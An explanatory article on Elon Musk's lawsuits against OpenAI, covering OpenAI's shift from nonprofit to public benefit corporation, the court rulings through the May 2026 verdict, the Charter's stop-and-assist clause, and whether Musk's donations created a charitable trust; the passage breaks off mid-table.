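# Lawsuits over OpenAI's founding charter and nonprofit mission

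## OpenAI's legal structure and the course of the lawsuit

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with a public-benefit purpose. Its founders feared that a single company, Google in particular, would end up controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In April 2018 the laboratory published the Charter, a short statement of principles that includes promises about safety. It also needed far more money than donors were giving, and over the following years it built one of the world's most valuable businesses. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the mission he had funded. A federal court dismissed his claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late, and nobody has yet ruled on whether the leaders betrayed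 that mission. The case is still the most prominent attempt to hold an AI developer to its founding commitments in court.

### From charity to public benefit corporation

An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders, who elect the directors and collect the profits. A nonprofit corporation has no shares and therefore no owners. A board of directors runs it, any surplus must go towards its stated purpose, and nobody can sell the organisation and keep the proceeds. Some nonprofits have "members" who can vote but have no financial stake. This structure protects the mission from people who want to profit from selling the organisation, but it also means there are no shareholders to sue if the directors stray from that mission. State attorneys general are responsible for holding directors to it, and how far private individuals may also do so became one of the main disputes in Musk's case.

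OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit) is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, so officials of both states later had a say in its affairs. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) named Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Musk as founders. Altman and Musk were co-chairs. The certificate of incorporation, the state filing that created the corporation and set its legal purpose, dedicated it to public benefit and ruled out private gain. The nonprofit's tax filings show about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020.

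By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would cost much more than that, and they discussed a for-profit arm. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), one version would have given Musk a majority interest and the right to fill four of twelve board seats, with one seat each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk told the jury that his majority would have shrunk quickly as new investors came in. The plan collapsed. Musk then suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, but that didn't happen either.

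On 11 March 2019, a year after Musk left the board, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's federal case, put the cap at "north of $250 billion" in her January 2026 ruling, the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. The nonprofit moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property and all of its employees into the subsidiary. Fortune (2026) dates the transfer of the core technology to 2023, but the judge placed it in 2019, when OpenAI LP was created. The difference matters because the case depended on dates.

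Microsoft supplied most of the early outside capital. The judge's account of its investments, in FindLaw's text of the order, runs as follows.

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Ceiling on Microsoft's return |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 per cent a year from January 2025 |
| Late 2024 | $750 million | No figure given |

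Microsoft's returns were capped at twenty times its first investment and six times each of the next two. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud computing supplier and gained rights to commercialise its models. The 2023 investment went into OpenAI Global, LLC, which replaced OpenAI LP as the vehicle for investors.

In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft that listed removing the nonprofit "from formal control" as one objective. OpenAI later proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge after all.

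The recapitalisation, which changed who held which claims on the company, took effect in October 2025. Ordinary shares in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, replaced the capped claims. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft received 27 per cent, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47 per cent. The foundation still controls OpenAI Group PBC because it appoints the directors, on terms it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

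These percentages date from October 2025 and are a poor guide to exact ownership in December 2026, because selling new shares dilutes existing ones. Valuations from the spring also vary. Fortune reported almost $1 trillion when the trial opened in late April, with a stock market listing possible as soon as late 2026, while KTVU's *Live updates* gave $852 billion around the time of the verdict. OpenAI was still privately held at the time of both reports, and they do not show whether it later went public.

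### The parties and the size of Musk's gift

Musk resigned from the nonprofit's board in February 2018. OpenAI has written that he put its chance of success at zero and planned to build a competitor inside Tesla. He kept paying the rent on its offices until September 2020. In March 2023 he started xAI, a direct competitor. It joined the lawsuit as a plaintiff in November 2024, and his rocket company, SpaceX, has since bought it. OpenAI has argued throughout that the suit is a competitor's attempt to slow it down.

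The defendants were Altman, chief executive since 2019; Brockman, the company's president; and the nonprofit with its many affiliated companies. Musk added Microsoft in November 2024, alleging among other things that it had knowingly helped the others breach their duties. Sutskever was not a defendant.

Court documents give different totals for Musk's donations to OpenAI. In March 2025, the judge referred to his "undisputed $44+ million donations" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Ten months later, she wrote "approximately $38 million". The figure probably changed because she had more evidence. She gave the first total at an early stage, working from what she called "a cursory record", and the second after the two sides had exchanged documents and taken testimony. The second total consists of $5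 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million in rent. Without the rent, it is about $25 million, or five quarterly payments, which fits the "about one year" of such payments in the trial report by Courthouse News. Musk gave the same $38 million total under oath, telling the jury on 29 April 2026, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," as Bloomberg reported.

After the trial, Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* still used the older figure of $44 million. Neither of the judge's orders reconciles this with the $38 million figure, which is the safer one. Gifts in kind might explain some of the gap, since Musk also gave Teslas to people at OpenAI, but this is a guess.

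Musk was one of the largest donors to the early nonprofit, but most of its money came from other people. His $38 million was less than a third of the $133.2 million that the nonprofit reported, although KTVU described it as "funded primarily by Musk". In 2023, Musk wrote on X that he had given $100 million. OpenAI had said in its 2015 founding announcement that its donors had committed $1 billion.

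### The course of the case

- **29 February 2024:** Musk sued in California state court.
- **11 June 2024:** He withdrew that suit.
- **5 August 2024:** He filed a new suit in the federal court for the Northern District of California.
- **4 March 2025:** Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied him a preliminary injunction.
- **1 May 2025:** She narrowed the claims.
- **15 January 2026:** She denied OpenAI's motion for summary judgment and granted part of Microsoft's.
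- **27 April 2026:** The trial opened in Oakland.
- **18 May 2026:** The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims.
- **December 2026:** Musk's announced appeal appears to have produced no ruling so far.

The state suit ended before any judge had ruled on its substance. Musk dropped it one day before a hearing on OpenAI's demurrer, the California procedure for testing whether a complaint's allegations, if true, would amount to a legal claim. The federal case was broader. Musk's *Complaint* led with promissory fraud (making a promise with no intention of keeping it) and added federal racketeering claims. It contained 26 claims after he amended it in November 2024.

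Musk and his co-plaintiffs asked for four preliminary injunctions, which are orders that keep things as they are until trial. One would have stopped OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff has to show that he is likely to win, that he will otherwise suffer harm no later judgment could repair, that the balance of hardship favours him, and that the order would serve the public interest. The judge refused all four requests. She called Musk's chance of success on the conversion "a toss-up" and offered an early trial. The refusal left OpenAI free to complete its recapitalisation while the case went on, and by the time a jury sat, Musk was asking the court to undo it.

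In April 2025 the judge split the case into two phases. The first covered the claims about OpenAI's founding promises and Musk's donations, and the second covered most of the remaining claims, chiefly the antitrust ones.

The judge's ruling of 1 May 2025 dealt with motions to dismiss, which test the complaint itself without weighing evidence. According to Midpage's summary (2025), she dismissed the claims for breach of an express contract, false advertising, and aiding and abetting fraud. Claims for breach of an implied contract, fraud, constructive fraud (a breach of a duty of trust that misleads someone), unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust (a legal duty to use property for a stated charitable purpose) survived. According to the list in OpenAI's motion, the judge dismissed thirteen of the 26 claims against the OpenAI defendants over several rulings. Musk dropped the implied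 contract claim in October 2025 and kept unjust enrichment in its place.

After that ruling, the parties went through discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The defendants then moved for summary judgment, which ends a claim before trial if no material fact is in real dispute. In deciding such a motion, the judge reads the evidence in the light most favourable to the party resisting it. She let all four remaining phase-one claims against OpenAI go forward, along with one against Microsoft for aiding and abetting a breach of duty, and dismissed two others against Microsoft. On the surviving claims, she found only that the evidence could support more than one account and that a trial would have to decide between them. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff overstated this when he told reporters that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly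 false assurances, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

At trial, Musk sought as much as $134 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the unwinding of the recapitalisation. Shortly before the trial, he asked that any damages go to the nonprofit instead of to him. Nine jurors heard three weeks of evidence and reached a verdict in less than two hours, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, meaning the judge could adopt or reject its verdict, and she adopted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict rested on the statute of limitations, which sets the deadline for filing a claim. The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered questions about timing and did not decide the allegations themselves.

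Musk immediately announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. An appeals court reviews the trial record for legal error, without holding a second trial, and can uphold the judgment or send the case back. OpenAI later wrote on its website that the court "has affirmed" the verdict. Lawyers normally use "affirmed" for a decision on appeal, but OpenAI may have meant only that the trial judge accepted the jury's finding, so the statement is weak evidence that the Ninth Circuit has ruled.

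### The takeover bid and OpenAI's counterclaims

Musk tried to buy OpenAI during the dispute over the injunction. On 10 February 2025 his lawyer sent the nonprofit's board a letter offering $97.375 billion from a group of investors. The nonprofit has no shares, so the group could not bypass the board by buying from shareholders, as a hostile bidder for an ordinary company can. It had to ask the board to sell it the assets. Fortune (2025) reported that the letter set a deadline of 10 May and requested access to OpenAI's facilities, books and records. The board rejected the offer.

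OpenAI submitted the letter to the court. Its lawyers pointed out that Musk was offering to buy the nonprofit's assets himself while arguing that they must not pass into private hands. Musk's lawyers called the bid "entirely irrelevant". The judge had already found his evidence insufficient for an injunction and did not need to settle the point, but she wrote in a footnote that the offer "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm".

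In April 2025 OpenAI countersued for unfair competition and interference with prospective business, calling the offer a "sham bid" meant to disrupt its business relationships. The judge allowed these counterclaims to proceed in August 2025, as Courthouse News noted, and assigned them to phase two. The jury that rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 therefore did not decide them.

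## What the founding texts promise and whether they form a contract

Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of breaking a promise, so the court had to ask what they had promised and to whom. The answer might be in four kinds of text from OpenAI's early years: the certificate of incorporation, the public announcement of December 2015, the founders' private emails and the Charter of April 2018. Safety comes up in the emails and takes up a good part of the Charter. The certificate's purpose clause and the passage of the announcement that Musk sued over are about public benefit, open-sourcing and money. Musk relied mostly on the emails and the certificate, and he wanted to enforce promises that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open.

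### Four kinds of text

The certificate of incorporation has the most legal force of the four founding texts, because it limits what the directors may do with the nonprofit's money and technology, and an attorney general can sue them if they exceed those limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the original wording in its injunction order. Under that wording, the corporation serves only charitable or educational ends and is "not organized for the private gain of any person". Its specific purpose is to fund the "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology is meant to "benefit the public", and OpenAI is to "seek to open source technology" for the public's benefit "when applicable".

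The ban on private gain has no exceptions. The commitment to open-sourcing (publishing software so that anyone can use and modify it) is much looser, since OpenAI only has to "seek to" do it, and only "when applicable". The purpose clause does not include safety, though a lawyer could argue that it is implied because an unsafe technology doesn't "benefit the public".

The purpose clause has changed since then. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, quotes it as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The coalition wanted officials to hold OpenAI to that wording. It read building AGI as one way to pursue the purpose, and argued that the purpose must come first when the two conflict.

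OpenAI reads its own history differently. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, it described its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, and a public charity as "the most effective vehicle" the founders could find for that mission (OpenAI, 2025). On that account, the mission is permanent and the nonprofit form is a means that OpenAI can replace. The letter is a little anachronistic, though, because its statement of the mission closely follows the 2018 Charter, while the original certificate mentions open source but not AGI.

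The certificate would not be a contract with Musk even if it supported him on every point, because OpenAI filed it with the state and donors don't sign it. In March 2025, the judge used it for a narrower purpose, in considering whether an injunction would serve the public interest. She accepted that the public would benefit from an injunction if a transfer to a for-profit company put the certificate's stated purposes at risk.

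The public announcement of 11 December 2015 is weaker still as a contract. Its best-known line gives OpenAI's goal as "to benefit humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Microsoft copied the sentence into an internal presentation the following year, so people outside OpenAI took it as a description of the organisation. A general announcement doesn't usually create a contract, because nobody in particular accepts it or gives anything in exchange. Its publisher can still be liable if it is misleading and somebody loses money by believing it.

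Private emails can form a contract if they show that people agreed on definite terms and that each side gave something. The founders' emails contain their earliest words on safety. According to FindLaw's text of the January 2026 order, the founders agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement". This states a priority clearly enough, but it doesn't commit anyone to a particular action, and Musk did not include it among the terms he sued over.

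The Charter contains far more on safety. In it, OpenAI commits to "doing the research required to make AGI safe" and to avoiding uses of AI "that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also declares that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own, as a trustee must. A fiduciary normally owes this duty to identifiable people or to a corporation, so the sentence is hard to apply literally. OpenAI published the Charter two months after Musk left the board. On its own, the Charter is a statement of policy that OpenAI can revise.

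The Charter also weakens the promise of openness, because in it OpenAI wrote that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing over time. Anyone who relies on the founding texts together therefore has to choose between an early hope of open-sourcing and a later warning that safety might require secrecy.

OpenAI has rewritten the mission summary in its filings many times. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) traced the versions and found that the word "safely" had disappeared by the time of the restructuring. A mission statement in a filing isn't a contract either, but the changes show why the exact text and date matter in this dispute.

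### The stop-and-assist clause

The most specific safety promise in these texts is the Charter's stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI first expresses concern that AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If another suitable project "comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

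Several conditions have to hold first. The other project must be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", which the Charter does not define. It must also be ahead of OpenAI and close to AGI, by which OpenAI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and that it would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements".

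The Charter names no outside judge of these conditions, so OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, how near it is to AGI and who is ahead. The last judgement is awkward because in a close race, when standing down would most relieve the pressure, both laboratories may sincerely believe they are ahead, and the clause would then require nothing of OpenAI. The words "typical" and "might" make the two-year threshold an example rather than a fixed condition. OpenAI also did not specify whether assistance would mean staff, computing power, money or the models themselves, and the rival would have to accept it.

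The clause still has some content. If OpenAI's own forecasts gave a careful competitor better-than-even odds of reaching AGI first within two years, and OpenAI kept competing, its leaders would struggle to reconcile that with the Charter. The clause also fits the rest of the Charter, in which OpenAI says it would "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to build safe and beneficial AGI. *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman making the same point: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

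OpenAI has used the clause to reassure the public. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause and the cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The recapitalisation of October 2025 removed the cap.

The stop-and-assist clause was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but OpenAI had published a newer set of principles on 26 April 2026, the day before Musk's trial opened. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not mention the Charter or the stop-and-assist promise. The closest it comes is saying that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could involve a pause, but it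 does not commit OpenAI to stop competing with another developer.

Euronews (2026) reported the new principles under a heading that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". The heading goes further than the evidence, since OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter. But OpenAI did not explain how the two lists fit together, even though Altman promised in the post presenting the new principles to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". In its public policy agenda of 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work.

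OpenAI is not entirely free to drop the old list of principles. Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, reported that one of the Delaware attorney general's conditions for the recapitalisation was that OpenAI Group PBC use the Charter's principles "to execute the mission". The announcement identifies the Charter by its web address, not by date or version. If OpenAI edited that page, it could argue that it was still following the Charter, and the state could reply that it had bargained for the text of October 2025.

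In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that it still stands by the clause, and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out. A published clause would not normally need confirming, but the request is reasonable because OpenAI's more recent statements leave the promise out.

### The "Founding Agreement"

Musk's first lawsuit, filed in California state court in February 2024, relied on an alleged "Founding Agreement" between him, Altman and Brockman rather than on the stop-and-assist clause. The complaint alleged two main terms. OpenAI would be a nonprofit that developed AGI for the benefit of humanity, not for shareholders, and it would make its technology open source except where safety required holding back. Safety was therefore an exception to openness in the alleged agreement, which included no separate promise to develop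 AI carefully.

No document has the title "Founding Agreement". Musk's lawyers assembled it from the certificate of incorporation and several years of correspondence. They argued that together these recorded a bargain in which Musk supplied money, advice and help with recruiting, and the others bound themselves to the two terms in return. He also pleaded promissory estoppel, a rule under which a court can enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it. OpenAI denied that any such agreement existed.

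A contract can consist of more than one document, so the missing title did not rule one out. The missing terms were a bigger problem, because it was unclear how long OpenAI had to remain a nonprofit, whether it could own a for-profit subsidiary, and who would decide when open-sourcing was too dangerous. At trial two years later, OpenAI's lawyers still maintained that nobody had promised the organisation would stay a nonprofit forever, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*.

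Musk withdrew the state case before a judge could test the contract theory, but he raised it again in his federal complaint. Judge Gonzalez Rogers first considered it in March 2025, in response to Musk's request for an injunction. She noted that apart from the emails there was "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions", and called it "debatable" whether the emails and Musk's social media posts were enough to create a contract or a charitable trust. She rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence its leaders had sought donations based on these commitments, but she also pointed to evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit.

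### The claims that survived in May 2025

Two months later, the judge decided which claims could go forward. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) considered each one separately, without weighing evidence. The table shows Musk's promise-based claims against OpenAI, Altman and, for most of them, Brockman.

| Claim | Ruling on 1 May 2025 | Later history |
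|---|---|---|
| Breach of express contract | Failed | Musk could not replead it |
| Breach of implied-in-fact contract | Survived | Musk gave it up in October 2025 |
| Breach of the implied covenant of good faith | Failed, with permission to rewrite it | Not among the claims left in January 2026 |
| Unjust enrichment | Survived | Went to trial, where the jury found it too late |
| Constructive fraud | Survived | Musk dropped it in April 2026 |
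| Fraud | Survived | Musk dropped it in April 2026 |
| False advertising under California law | Failed | Musk could not replead it |

An express contract is one that the parties have stated in writing or aloud. Both sides accepted that no single document contained one. Musk argued that emails between 2015 and 2019 added up to a contract. The judge wrote, "The Court disagrees," and gave no further reasons. Her ruling ended the claim that the "Founding Agreement" was an express contract, but it offers little guidance on what the emails would have needed to contain to form one.

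An implied-in-fact contract is a real agreement shown by the parties' conduct. For example, a customer who sits down in a barber's chair agrees to pay for the haircut without mentioning money. The judge found that Musk had adequately alleged such a contract based on the defendants' conduct, along with his own performance, their breach and the harm to him, but she did not find that the contract existed. She dismissed a related claim for breach of the duty of good faith, which is implied in every contract, because it rested on the same conduct as the contract claim.

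A plaintiff claiming unjust enrichment must show that the defendant received a benefit and unjustly kept it at the plaintiff's expense, but doesn't have to prove an agreement. This claim survived because it rested on the same allegations as the implied contract claim and the two fraud claims, which had also survived.

California's false advertising statute lets a person sue if he lost money because of a misleading public statement. Musk's claim under it failed because he had helped write the statement he cited, the December 2015 announcement, as his own exhibits showed. The judge said he would need to identify "some statements that Musk did not help author". By his own complaint, he had also agreed to fund the project that June, before the announcement appeared. An outsider who gave money after reading the announcement would not have faced these problems, but he might have faced others, since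 the statute mainly covers the sale of goods and services.

Fraud was Musk's strongest claim based on a promise at this stage. A plaintiff alleging fraud has to show that the defendant knowingly made a false statement, intending the plaintiff to rely on it, and that the plaintiff reasonably did so and was harmed as a result. Federal courts also require more detail in fraud complaints than in most others. The judge held that Musk had met the standard by alleging that the defendants promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit to get his contributions, which they intended to use to build a for-profit business. She called the statements "actionable non-puffery". Puffery is vague boasting that no sensible person relies on, and it includes much of what organisations publish about their values.

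The judge would not extend the fraud claim to Microsoft. The alleged false promises ran from 2015 to early 2019, and Microsoft did nothing that could have assisted a for-profit transition until July 2019, which was too late to have aided the alleged fraud. Musk's claim that Microsoft had interfered with his implied contract survived, but only for as long as he kept the contract claim.

He gave that up on 9 October 2025. The judge had ordered him to choose between overlapping theories, and he kept unjust enrichment. His reason does not appear in the May 2025 order or the January 2026 order. His lawyers conceded that the choice ended his interference claim against Microsoft. It also meant that no court would decide whether OpenAI had made a contract with him.

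The alleged agreement still figured in the unjust enrichment claim, which the judge described in January 2026 as resting on "an implied agreement" whose terms OpenAI had failed to follow. OpenAI objected that Musk could not recover because he had never expected payment. The judge replied that this requirement applies to people who provide services, and Musk's claim was not about services. Even so, he had moved to a weaker position if his aim was to make OpenAI keep its word, because the usual remedy for unjust enrichment is restitution, in which the defendant hands back what it gained.

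### Brockman's notes and the end of the fraud claim

Breaking a promise made in good faith is not fraud, so Musk needed evidence of what Altman and Brockman were thinking when they reassured him. In discovery he got some from Brockman's files, which Musk's side called a "diary".

In September 2017, during an argument over a for-profit arm, Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit. Altman and Brockman both sent word that they wanted to continue with the nonprofit. That same month, Brockman wrote privately that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

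Brockman's most damaging entries date from November. On the 6th, he and Sutskever met Musk and presented ways to raise more charitable money. Brockman then wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social purpose. He wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if "three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He added that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him", and that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, in a passage headed "our plan", he added that "making the billions" would be nice.

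The judge held that a jury could read these notes as evidence that Brockman meant to deceive. That is a fair reading, though not the only one. Her order treats Brockman as admitting that a statement of commitment would be "a lie", but he wrote that it would turn out to have been a lie if OpenAI converted three months later. OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary sixteen months later. Brockman could also have written "Don't want to say that we're committed" because he wanted to avoid making a false promise. But he and Altman had already given Musk assurances, and in January 2018 Brockman was still telling Musk that OpenAI would "try [its] best" to remain a nonprofit. The notes are good evidence that Brockman was torn and knew Musk would feel cheated, but weaker evidence that he had a settled plan to deceive Musk. They reveal little about Altman's intentions.

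OpenAI also argued that Musk had not believed the reassurances. He had testified that in 2017 he began to suspect he was "being swindled", after which he stopped his quarterly payments. Musk answered that the reassurances had worked, since he kept paying the rent until September 2020. The judge left this question to the jury, along with whether he had sued in time. OpenAI also objected that most of the money had arrived before the statements. She held that this was relevant to the size of any damages and the deadline for suing, but did not defeat the claim. The objection was still serious, because Musk gave just under $10 million of his $38 million after leaving the board in February 2018.

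The jury never had to decide these questions. On 24 April 2026, three days before the trial opened, the judge granted Musk's request to drop the fraud claims. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) gives only one reason, that Musk wanted to "streamline" the case. Of the original 26 claims, only unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust remained.

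The decision may have been tactical, though the reasons given here are guesses. To prove fraud, Musk would have had to show that the others were lying and that he believed them, and his own testimony about being swindled made the second part difficult. Without a fraud claim, he could concentrate on what OpenAI had done with the money. The jury's verdict on the remaining claims was also only advisory, and the judge who would make the final decision had already called the evidence for his trust theory "highly suggestive". The trial went ahead without any claim that depended on whether Brockman's reassurances were lies.

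### Promises to a donor and promises to the public

All of Musk's claims based on promises required a connection between the words and Musk himself, through a bargain he had joined, a statement he had believed, or money he had given. He could at least argue that he had such a connection, because he had negotiated with the other founders and paid for much of the early work. The stop-and-assist clause is a promise to nobody in particular, so the same legal theories are hard to apply to it.

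Suppose OpenAI's own forecasts showed that a careful rival was likely to reach AGI within eighteen months, and OpenAI kept competing. Someone suing for breach of contract would have to show that OpenAI made the Charter's promise to stop competing in exchange for something. The Charter's wording suggests it did not, since OpenAI planned to make "case-by-case agreements" later, presumably with the rival. A fraud claim would require proof that OpenAI never meant to keep the promise when it made it in April 2018. Changing its mind later under commercial pressure would not be fraud. An unjust enrichment claim might return a donation to someone who gave because of the clause, but it would not make OpenAI stop competing.

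A donor who gave after April 2018, or an employee who turned down another job because of the Charter, would have a better argument than a member of the public, because each could describe a personal decision that the promise influenced. Musk could not easily make that argument because his large quarterly gifts had stopped before the Charter existed. He did try to enforce a promise to open-source OpenAI's models, but a court order to do so could have overridden the Charter's statement that safety might require less publication.

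A public promise can gain legal force if someone with authority to enforce it writes it into a binding document, and the attorneys general partly did this with OpenAI's Charter in October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The coalition welcomed this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist, but warned that the clause would bind the company legally only if it were in OpenAI Group PBC's certificate of incorporation, which it isn't. The attorneys general could still object if OpenAI ignored the Charter, but they would be enforcing a promise to use its "principles", which is looser than a promise to follow every sentence.

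The new certificate contains a safety provision that the 2015 one lacked. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security issues. They could refuse to stand down for a rival on the ground that it would cost investors money only if standing down counted as an ordinary business decision rather than a safety or security issue. As of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

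## Whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust

When Musk gave up his contract claim, he kept his claim that his donations had created a charitable trust, which was another way to give the founders' words legal force. If he had donated his $38 million for a particular charitable purpose and OpenAI had accepted it on those terms, OpenAI might have been bound by them even without a contract. The claim was one of two against OpenAI that reached trial, and much of the argument was about whether Musk had attached any terms to his gifts.

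### Trusts, conditional gifts and ordinary donations

In a trust, a person or organisation called the trustee has legal title to property but can use it only for the benefit of others. A private trust has identifiable beneficiaries, such as the donor's grandchildren, who can sue if the trustee misuses the property. A charitable trust benefits the public or an open-ended group, such as the sick, so the state's attorney general normally enforces it.

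In *City of Palm Springs v. Living Desert Reserve* (1999), the California Court of Appeal listed three elements of a charitable trust: the donor (the "settlor") must properly show an intention to create a trust, there must be property for the trust to hold, and the purpose must be charitable. Musk could easily meet the last two because he had given money to a charity, so the dispute was about his intention.

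The Palm Springs case also shows how a trust differs from a conditional gift. In 1986 the city accepted thirty acres on the condition that it keep them as a desert wildlife preserve forever. Less than three years later, it decided it wanted a golf course there instead. The Living Desert Reserve had a right to the land if the city broke the condition, so the city offered $200,000 for that right and then went to court to take it by eminent domain. The trial judge reluctantly approved, but the appeal court reversed the decision. The recipient of a conditional gift like this one owns the property outright and has no enforceable duty to meet the condition, but it can lose the property if it breaks the condition.

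Vogel (2005), in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, applied the same distinction to a gift of money. A foundation had given $1 million for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The signed agreement set out the professor's qualifications, required yearly accounts, and redirected the money to the university's San Francisco medical school if UCLA broke the terms. The foundation sued, alleging that UCLA had chosen an unqualified professor. UCLA replied that the gift was a charitable trust, which only the attorney general could enforce. Vogel, writing for the appeal court, found that the gift was a conditional contract on the limited record at that stage, and added that the donor could have sued even if it had created a trust.

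Judge Gonzalez Rogers relied on the UCLA case in both of her main rulings on Musk's trust claim, although the court in that case did not find a trust and the donor had a signed document with detailed terms, which Musk lacked. She also cited it for the rule that courts prefer to read a gift as a trust rather than as a conditional gift. Vogel explained that forfeiture of the property is a harsh remedy and does not make the recipient carry out the donor's purpose. The preference for trusts helps when a gift plainly has terms and the court has to decide what kind they are, so it does not rebut OpenAI's position that Musk's gifts had no terms.

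According to FindLaw's text of the judge's January 2026 order, a gift for a charity's "general purposes" does not create a charitable trust, but a gift to the same charity for a specific purpose, such as medical research, does. The judge took this distinction from the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of trust law that American courts often follow.

A charity can't spend even an ordinary donation however it likes. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) cited a 1953 decision in which the California Supreme Court treated all the assets of a charitable corporation as subject to a charitable trust because of the purposes in its founding documents. Courts use "charitable trust" both for this general duty to use assets for the charity's purposes and for the duty that a particular gift creates. OpenAI accepted that it had the general duty, as every charity does, but Musk was trying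 to prove a trust based on the terms of his own gifts.

| Arrangement | Source of the duty | If the recipient breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary donation to a charitable corporation | The corporation's stated purposes | The attorney general can act |
| Conditional gift | A condition attached to the gift | The recipient can lose the property |
| Charitable trust created by a gift | The donor's expressed intention to bind the recipient | A court can order the recipient to use the property as promised |

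In April 2020, OpenAI amended its certificate of incorporation, replacing the aim to "seek to open source technology" with an aim to "seek to distribute it". The amendment may have ended the open-sourcing commitment, at least for the future, if that commitment was only a corporate purpose. But if it was also a term of Musk's gifts, the amendment would not have removed that restriction from the money he had already given.

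### The purpose of Musk's gifts

To win on this theory, Musk had to show that he gave for a specific purpose, that OpenAI accepted the money on that basis, that the purpose included remaining a nonprofit, and that OpenAI then broke the terms. He testified before trial that he gave on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and stay a nonprofit. He had no gift agreement to prove this, so he relied on emails, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed in its injunction order.

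| Date | Exchange | Value as evidence of a trust |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman described plans for a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all" | Shows a shared plan before Musk gave money, but not a condition on his gifts |
| December 2015 | Musk congratulated the founders and wrote that "we have right on our side" | Shows enthusiasm |
| February 2016 | Musk wrote that he feared losing to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and would accept "whatever it takes" to hire the best people | Gives a motive for donating, with no limit on how OpenAI could spend the money |
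| March 2016 | Brockman described OpenAI's altruistic aims, and Musk replied, "Sounds good" | Shows agreement on the aims |
| April 2016 | Musk wrote that they created OpenAI so that no "one company or person" would control AI | States a purpose clearly, but does not mention donations |
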